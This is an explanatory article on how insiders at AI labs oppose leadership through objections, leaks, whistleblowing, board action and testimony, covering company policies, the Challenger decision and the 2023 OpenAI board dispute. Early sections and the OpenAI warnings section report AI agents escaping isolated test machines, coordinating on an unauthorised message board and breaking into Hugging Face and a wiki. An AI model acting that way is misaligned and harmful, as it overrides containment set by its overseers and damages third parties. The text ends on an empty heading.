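# Insider dissent, leaks and cooperation with investigators in AI labs

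## Who the insiders are and the ways they oppose leadership

Insider dissent at an artificial intelligence (AI) company is any act by which someone with inside knowledge opposes a decision or the conduct of the company's leadership. The insiders are current and former employees, contractors, officers and directors. Some object only in meetings or memos. Others sign open letters, resign in public, pass documents to reporters, talk to outside safety researchers, report to a government office or answer questions under oath. Most cases come from frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) that train the most capable models.

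Insiders matter because labs do much of their work before anyone outside can examine it. A company trains and tests a model, and often uses it for its own research, before releasing it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, argues that serious dangers could arise in that period, and that the public may never learn whether a lab keeps its voluntary safety promises unless insiders are willing to speak.

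One example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some safeguards off, on computers it intended to isolate from the internet. The agents (copies of a model that each work through a task on their own) got out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined an attack on Hugging Face. They broke into its production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on warning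 signs, the first of which appeared weeks before that announcement.

So the public first heard of the breach from the victim, and no insider had to speak. But Hugging Face could see only its own side. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's technical report, but the agents' messages, their recorded reasoning and the history of similar trouble since May were all in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI later let in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour and risks of AI models. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the premises, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. However, OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the arrangement, and its own investigation was out of scope. Fortune's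 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR has since asked for more access in such cases, including complete transcripts and interviews with staff, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.

The request for interviews makes sense because insiders know about decisions that outsiders can't easily discover, such as who wanted to stop a test, who overruled them, and what the leadership knew at the time. Outsiders can sometimes find the effects of an incident without help. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site, which the company had reportedly known for months. The article's summary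 says that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little too strong given the wiki case, but it is much closer to the truth for decisions.

### Who knows what inside a lab

The number of potential insiders has grown quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by 30 September 2026, according to figures from the company's share filing reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

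Few of them see the whole company. A researcher on a training run knows how the model behaves and may know nothing of the launch plan. Executives know the launch plan and rely on summaries of the research, and directors depend largely on what the executives bring to the board. Contractors can hold knowledge that nobody senior has looked at closely: more than 30 current and former xAI annotation workers, who review a model's exchanges with users, described requests for child sexual abuse material, in a case collected by AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*. (AIWI is the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for better channels.)

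Leaders may also not know what their staff know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team saw message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know the board existed. An employee who objects may therefore be telling leaders something new. The objection becomes opposition only if leaders know about the problem and carry on.

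### Whistleblowing, leaks, exit and voice

The usual academic definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli. They define a whistleblower as a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to a person or body that may be able to act on them. For AI labs, it helps to mention danger explicitly, since many worries concern harm that has not happened yet, and to allow for honest mistakes. Whistleblowing then means telling someone who may be able to act about conduct that the insider believes is illegal, dangerous or illegitimate.

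Under this definition, a report to the company's own safety committee counts as whistleblowing if the committee can act on it. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a person can easily be both a whistleblower and a disgruntled employee, though Transformer observes that companies sometimes dispute which of the two a source is. The legal category is narrower. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Nolan quotes, says that California's protection against dismissal covers reports to government or inside the company, but not reports to the press or private third parties.

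A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to someone outside the company, usually a reporter, and is usually anonymous. Whistleblowing is defined by the kind of conduct disclosed and who is told, so many disclosures are both. AIWI tracked 30 anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 of them as AI safety concerns. Its published list also includes insiders' accounts of stalled progress on Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, which are leaks but hard to call whistleblowing unless somebody was deceiving investors or the government. AIWI selected its cases, so the count doesn't show how common leaks are. Some of the sources were not lab insiders. For example, the accounts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon came partly from Pentagon officials.

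An older distinction, between exit and voice, applies to both terms. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit), or they can stay and try to change it through complaint, argument or protest (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps a person from leaving at once and so gives voice time to work. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first and the organisation loses its best critics.

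Hirschman also saw that people who leave an organisation whose output affects everybody, unlike customers who switch from a bad product, still have to live with that output. They therefore have a reason to leave noisily and fight from outside. A researcher who thinks their lab is building something dangerous to the world is in that position, which probably best explains why AI resignations so often come with a public statement.

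Employees of AI labs can oppose the chief executive out of loyalty to the company's stated purpose, if they took the job because of that purpose. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, as quoted in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### Eight acts and one skipped test

Three questions help predict what happens to insiders who speak out: what they disclose, to whom, and with whose permission. These questions are more useful than the categories "exit" and "voice," which are too coarse because an email to a manager and a document sent to a newspaper both count as voice.

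| Act | What the insider discloses | To whom | With whose permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | A concern and the facts behind it | A manager, a safety team, an internal hotline | The company's |
| Action by directors or officers | Facts about management, often with a demand or a vote | The board or fellow executives | The authority of the office |
| Open letter | A shared position, usually without secrets | The public | None needed, unless a contract restricts criticism |
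| Public resignation | Reasons for leaving, in general or in detail | The public | None needed for opinions, subject to contract |
| Leak | Confidential facts or documents | Usually a reporter | Nobody's |
| Talk with an outside evaluator | Technical facts about models or incidents | An organisation such as METR | The company's, within an agreed scope |
| Report to an authority | Evidence of a suspected violation or danger | A regulator, prosecutor or attorney general | The law's, for the reports it covers |
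| Testimony | Answers to questions, normally under oath | A court or a legislature | The law's, which may also compel the answers |

To see how the rows differ, suppose a lab's safety policy promises to test, before every release, whether the new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The lab is running late and releases a model without the test, and an engineer on the evaluation team finds the results folder empty.

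The engineer writes to the head of safety and asks for an explanation of the empty folder. This is an internal objection, because no information has left the company. The head of safety takes the matter to the board, where a director demands the results from the chief executive and moves to withdraw the model until somebody runs the test. The director needs no permission to ask, because overseeing the company is part of the job. Suppose instead that the board never hears about the folder, and the engineer and forty colleagues sign an open letter calling on all labs to let outsiders confirm that promised tests took place. The letter need not mention the empty folder, and most readers would never guess that it existed. If she resigns and posts that she no longer trusts the company to test its models, the public learns her judgement but still doesn't know about the folder.

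If she sent a screenshot of the folder to a reporter and asked to stay anonymous, she would be leaking. If an outside evaluator under contract with the lab asked her which tests the team ran, sending the same screenshot would be part of her job. Sending it to that evaluator privately, outside the agreed scope, would be an unauthorised disclosure and, by the definition above, a leak, even though no journalist is involved. If she sent it to the state attorney general, the company's permission would no longer matter, and the question would be whether a statute covers the report. A legislative committee could also summon her a year later and ask her under oath whether the lab ran the test, and she would have to answer truthfully or find a legal ground to refuse.

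The folder is empty in all eight versions, but some listeners are much better able to check the claim than others. The board can demand the files, while a reader of the resignation post can only decide whether to believe her.

In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, including a tester of its o3 model, told the *Financial Times* that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days. They also said that it tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. According to AIWI, METR, then an external partner of OpenAI, corroborated the account. The public therefore got much the same information from anonymous sources and from one of OpenAI's own partners.

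Insiders often oppose leadership in several ways, one after another. The journalist writing in Transformer reports that sources usually raise a concern informally, generally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the press or legislators. These sources may not be representative, because a reporter only meets people for whom the earlier steps failed, and not, for example, an engineer whose manager agreed to run a missing test.

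### Working conditions that raise the cost

Most employees of American AI companies work at will, which means either side can end the job at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. An employer can therefore dismiss a critic without proving misconduct. A critic who believes they were fired for objecting has to find a law that prohibits dismissal on that ground, then show that the objection was the cause. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff are at-will and that dismissal can cost them large future payouts.

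Those payouts come from equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which in the largest labs can be worth far more than salary. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's filing shows that on 30 June 2026 the company's outstanding stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. About $50.1 billion of that was in vested options, which the holders had already earned. The other $48 billion or so still depended on conditions, usually that the employee stays. These totals cover everybody who holds options, so they don't show how much any one engineer would lose.

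Even vested shares tie their owner to the company. While a firm is private, staff can normally sell only when it arranges or allows a sale, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with a purchase of about $4.7 billion of shares from selected holders, including current and former employees. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while most existing holders faced restrictions of up to 180 days on the rest. Until employees can sell, a disclosure that lowers the share price also reduces the wealth of the person who made it. Once they can sell, leaving costs them less, so one might expect more of them to leave and speak, though it is too early to know.

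Owning shares gives employees little formal power. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, and the share class that the company created for its other employees carries a vote only on certain questions.

The field is also small. A researcher who wants to work on the most capable models has perhaps half a dozen serious employers. Many of their senior people know each other, so they would hear about an applicant known for disclosing secrets. How much this deters people probably depends on who they are. Labs compete hard for well-known researchers, who can often find another job within weeks, while contract annotators have much less bargaining power.

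AI labs have trade secrets worth protecting, which can include training methods, the design of their computing systems and the models themselves. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic names insiders with access to its systems as a possible threat to its proprietary data, and warns that outsiders could pressure employees to hand over sensitive material. This secrecy creates a problem for would-be whistleblowers, because the best evidence of a safety failure may be in the same document as a technique that rivals want. For example, the evaluation plan that shows why the test mattered could reveal far more than the engineer's screenshot of an empty folder, which gives away very little.

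Finally, the conduct that worries an insider may be legal. Whistleblower laws developed around fraud, pollution, unsafe workplaces and other identifiable violations. If the invented lab's test was only a voluntary promise, skipping it may not have broken any law, unless a statute such as California's SB 53, which sets transparency duties for frontier developers, gives the promise legal force. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protections for reporting breaches of existing law might not easily cover a warning about existential risk. He thought a public-health standard might cover some catastrophic dangers, but was less sure it would cover a model's growing ability to persuade people.

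## Objecting through internal channels

An employee of an AI company who sees a problem can usually report it to a manager, a safety committee, the legal or compliance office, an anonymous hotline or the board. Most start with their manager, who knows the work and can often fix a small problem the same day, but may also have set the deadline that caused it. A safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and advises leadership on releases. It can assess technical concerns, but it depends on project teams for the facts.

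The compliance office checks that the company follows the law and its own rules, while the legal office advises and defends the company. Either can start an investigation. A hotline is usually a website or phone line, often provided by an outside supplier, that lets the company exchange messages with someone who stays anonymous. The board can overrule the chief executive, but few engineers have spoken to a director.

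If the engineer who found the results folder empty complains to the head of safety, and he is the one who skipped the test, he will be judging his own conduct. She needs a recipient who is independent of the person she is complaining about. The recipient should also have to answer by a set date, or he can put off her email until the model is released. A written record helps later if executives claim that nobody told them, or if she has to prove that she complained before they dismissed her. If she is told that the test was unnecessary, she needs a way to appeal to someone more senior without the head of safety being able to block her. Even a route that produces a quick answer and a good record can fail, as one did in 1986.

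### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast at Cape Canaveral was well below freezing, and they worried about how the cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between booster segments. At ignition, pressure inside the booster bent each joint slightly open, and the O-rings had to spring out within a fraction of a second to keep hot gas from escaping through the gap.

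Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, who knew the seals well, argued that cold rubber would move too slowly. In bench tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Earlier launches also gave some support. On the coldest, with the rings at about 53°F, more soot had got past a primary ring than on any other. Thiokol expected the rings to be below 30°F this time, so its vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until they were at 53°F or warmer.

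Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The objection was fair given the data they had, because the engineers had mostly compared flights that had damage. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the accident, later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 launches with the rings at 66°F or warmer had shown heat damage, compared with all four colder launches. The engineers were right, but nobody charted this comparison that night, though it was the best evidence for their view.

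The Marshall managers reacted sharply. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, its most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly put out photographs of the soot, but both gave up when the managers didn't respond. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Joe Kilminster, one of the four, told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive, and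 later sent a signed copy of his statement. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

The Commission reported in June 1986 that Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the director of Marshall about the objection early the next morning. They did not tell Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, or Jesse Moore, who gave the final approval, because they thought they had settled the matter at their own level. The Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition, and that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. It also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate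 a major customer.

Boisjoly got his answer within the hour, and there was a paper record. But the managers judged his objection while the customer waited on the line, and he could reach Moore only through people who had already overruled him. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Years of flying with damaged seals, she says, had taught them to treat the damage as normal. If she is right, direct access to Moore might have helped less than the Commission supposed, because he may have shared their standards.

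### Warnings at OpenAI

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach of Hugging Face. According to the article, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response. Two employees also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed their questions or acted too slowly.

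The Times saw the messages, so the warning and the reply are better documented than most such claims. The only evidence that nothing changed afterwards is the employees' account. (The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses.) Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes all security reports and concerns seriously and has internal channels for safety issues. He said it recognised a need to move faster, had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. These statements don't address whether executives put the release date ahead of the warning.

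The warnings reached Congress through the newspaper. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats cited them in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its 31 August reply to an earlier letter.

Constantin reports that, on the day of the House letter, OpenAI said its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the July events. This suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring. But OpenAI built those monitors after it knew what the agents had done, and a system built in the spring might have missed it.

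A second set of warnings concerned theft from OpenAI. In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that staff had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their main complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Three of the people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed environments, where researchers test new models.

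OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, answered that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled code repositories. It also said that the shared repository doesn't hold the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and that the company now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the sources told Reuters that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

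Some later events fit the complaint. The security firm Hacktron said its researchers broke into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the shared code. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia.

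In 2023 the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration, and he shared it with some directors after an outsider hacked into the company. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, the company admonished him for this and later dismissed him. The official reason was leaking, but by his account the company told him that he would have kept his job without the memo. OpenAI told reporters in 2024 that the concerns he raised, including to the board, did not lead to his departure. In October 2026, after dismissing three other researchers, it said more generally that it has never terminated employees for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

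OpenAI's record is hard to judge from these cases alone, because reporters seldom hear about the warnings that executives acted on, and only the company knows how many there were.

### What the written policies promise

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy (2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means a breach of the law or company policy, or a health and safety risk at work. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the person who reported normally gets an update within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

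A safety concern, meaning a good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm, gets a different review. OpenAI's compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the team can close the matter. Otherwise, it can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

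In a case like the two employees' emails, if executives had read the warning, weighed it against the release date and said no, compliance could have found that the right people had made an informed decision. The same review might have helped before the Challenger launch, because Moore was not informed. OpenAI's reason for the lighter procedure is that safety questions need a lot of context and that colleagues can disagree about them in good faith. This reason has some merit, since researchers might argue less freely if every technical dispute could become an investigation. But when an employee thinks that informed executives are making a dangerous decision, the procedure doesn't require anyone to rule on whether the decision is dangerous.

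OpenAI forbids any adverse action for raising a concern in good faith, including dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and deliberate isolation. It exempts "honest feedback or performance management", so a critic whose reviews suddenly turn bad would have to show that the feedback was not honest. Staff may also report to any outside authority without telling the company first.

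OpenAI does not clearly protect staff who talk to reporters. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) collects companies' answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In one question, the institute asked whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies, and its 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

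Anthropic's published policy is narrower and covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests for and guards against catastrophic risks. AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other violations under policies it has not made public. Staff can report anonymously through an outside platform to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the scaling policy. Anthropic expanded the channels in February 2026, published the new version on 24 March, and added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The policy protects reports of broken promises, so its reach depends on what Anthropic has promised, and Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy in the same month. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two channels for other concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

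As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Most public information about their policies comes from the survey and from codes of conduct, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reviewed. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower policy that the institute could not find. Google DeepMind's survey answers are the most generous of the group, and xAI's are the thinnest. xAI said its policy covers only violations of laws and regulations, so it would not cover our engineer's report if she worked there and the skipped test had been only a voluntary promise.

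| Company and basis | Who may report | Who receives it | Retaliation barred | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (published policy, January 2026) | Employees, interns, agents and contractors; former employees where EU law requires it | Manager, compliance, HR, legal, security investigators or anonymous line | Dismissal, demotion, fewer responsibilities, harassment, isolation | Reporter learns the outcome of a misconduct case as far as privacy and law allow |
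| Anthropic (published policy on scaling-policy breaches; survey) | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and evaluators | Responsible Scaling Officer, through an anonymous platform | Retaliation for reporting a breach, with set penalties and a complaints procedure | No deadline given in the survey |
| Google DeepMind (Google's code of conduct; survey) | Employees and the extended workforce | Board member, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, exclusion, harassment, blacklisting, lawsuits | Outcome within 90 days; reporter may go to regulators if the company misses its deadlines |
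| Meta (code of conduct) | Employees | Channels in the code, including an integrity line | Retaliation in general terms | Investigation, with details in an unpublished policy |
| xAI (survey) | Staff; details unpublished | Manager, HR, legal or a public authority | No specific forms listed | No deadlines |

The survey answers date from 2025, and nobody outside the companies has verified them. They describe what a policy allows, but staff at xAI or Google DeepMind may have a very different experience of using it.

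None of the five is known to publish how many reports it receives and what came of them. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, calls this second-level transparency and has been asking for it, according to Transformer. OpenAI had not committed to it when that article appeared. AIWI found no such commitment in the 2026 policy, and no promise of the regular reports to directors that California law requires. These figures would be the simplest way to test OpenAI's statement that it takes every concern seriously. A company could publish them without revealing secrets, for example by stating that it received 40 safety concerns in a year, sent six to the board and changed a release because of two.

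### The legal department as recipient

Critics of these systems object most often to the role of company lawyers. Transformer complained that OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to answer for the company if the matter became public. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially where the legal department handles reports.

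The conflict arises because a company lawyer's client is the company. If our engineer tells an in-house lawyer about the empty folder so that the company can get legal advice, the conversation is usually privileged, which means a court can't force anyone to reveal it. The privilege belongs to the company. If the company dismissed her and she sued, it could refuse to hand over the lawyer's notes of the meeting where she complained, although she could still testify to the facts herself. The legal department she complained to would also direct the company's defence.

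The lawyers can be defended, though, because they owe their duty to the company and not to the executive who skipped the test. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who knows that an officer is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury must normally report it to a higher authority, if necessary the board. No equivalent rule binds an engineering manager. A good lawyer also knows what retaliation costs in court and can warn a manager against it. But the rule depends on a violation of a legal duty, so it helps much less when the danger is lawful. Many AI safety concerns are about lawful dangers, and the criticism is strongest in those cases.

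OpenAI's compliance team now runs the company's hotline and tracks each concern, and OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval.

AIWI considers OpenAI's change a partial fix because the policy does not show how independent the compliance function is from the legal department, HR or the executives. OpenAI's legal team is still among those that handle suspected violations, according to OpenAI's post announcing the revision. The misconduct procedure is also weak at the end, because the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome" and the policy gives an employee who disagrees no appeal. In its survey answer, OpenAI named a board member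 or board committee as a possible recipient of reports, but the policy's examples of where to report include neither.

The new arrangement is probably good enough for a complaint about a colleague or a careless team. But moving the report from legal to compliance changes little when the complaint is about the chief executive, if both offices answer to him. AIWI recommends that insiders with a high-stakes concern see an independent lawyer before they report it, because that lawyer would represent the employee.

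## When directors and senior staff move against a chief executive

Inside a company, only the board has the authority to act on a complaint about the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, partly on evidence from two of his most senior colleagues. Four days later they agreed to take him back. Several of the people involved have since described these events under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, who accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

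### What a board can do and what it needs

A board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and can demand the company's records. Most large American companies are registered in Delaware. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026) quotes the clause in Delaware law that places a corporation's business and affairs under the board's direction. Directors normally need only a majority vote to dismiss a chief executive, and they don't have to prove misconduct or publish their reasons.

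But most directors are part-time and have no staff of their own. In the invented case of the skipped test, a director could demand the results folder but would depend on somebody who works for the chief executive to hand it over and explain why it was empty. After a dismissal, the board also needs a successor who can start the same day, and senior managers who will tell staff, customers and lenders that the company will keep operating.

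At an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. Kathleen Day, who teaches corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, said in The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) that the board's duty is to those shareholders and not to the chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, however, a nonprofit controlled the business that raised money from investors. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Their duty was to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI (2023) announced its chief executive's dismissal, it noted that most of the directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but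 had no seat on the board.

This made the directors unusually free, because they could accept large losses if they thought the mission required it and no investor could vote them out. But it also left them without allies, because the people with money at stake, including most employees, had no formal say. The most effective option for those people was to threaten to leave.

### The evidence against Altman

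The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; its president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority required four votes, so the three independents could not remove Altman unless an insider joined them.

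In a deposition (sworn questioning by lawyers before a trial) on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the board majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". At the trial, he confirmed that he had discussed it for a long time with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

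After Sutskever raised his concerns with the three independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He believed dismissing Altman was the right response. He sent the directors the memo in a form that would disappear because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), describes weeks of secret conversations between Sutskever and the three directors.

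Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section of the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Murati later described what seems to be the same episode under oath. She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the review, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If his statement was false, it would have let the company bypass its own safety check without anyone openly deciding to.

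OpenAI's lawyers showed in the deposition how little Sutskever had checked. He had not asked Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer involved, what Kwon had told Altman, and he did not know whether the model eventually went through the review. The memo repeated a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He said that it hadn't occurred to him, and that he fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but that no new facts had changed his view. The memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them.

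Many of the incidents in the 52-page memo rested on one witness, so it contained much less independent evidence than its length suggests. Sutskever's own testimony also needs some caution, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

The directors also relied on their own dealings with Altman. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to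 GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one.

At the trial, Toner testified by video that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley, who also gave evidence about the decision, had written with Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024 that senior leaders had privately brought them grave concerns, including that Altman cultivated a culture of lying. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Toner said the rumour that a research breakthrough called Q* prompted the dismissal was "totally false".

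Toner had her own dispute with Altman over a paper she co-authored in October 2023, which criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot. The Decoder reported that Altman allegedly tried to have her removed, playing directors' statements off against each other in one-to-one meetings. Sutskever thought the paper was close to obviously inappropriate for a director and said he had at one point supported asking her to leave.

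Altman disputes that he is dishonest, and told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI has said that his ownership of the fund was a temporary legal arrangement in which he had no financial interest. ChatGPT's release also seemed less clearly a matter for the board at the time than it does now, because OpenAI released it as a research preview based on technology it already offered, and few people there expected it to attract so much attention. On Toner, Altman said in March 2024 that he had believed a director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled it with more grace. In a January 2025 essay, he called the whole episode a failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself.

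These replies address some of the incidents better than they address the directors' main argument. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF, in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, that the board wasn't getting the information it needed to do its job, and that the job was impossible without trust in the chief executive. A part-time director who has to verify everything the chief executive says can't oversee much. That would be reason enough to dismiss a chief executive even if each misstatement was small, provided they were real and there were enough of them.

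### From dismissal to reinstatement

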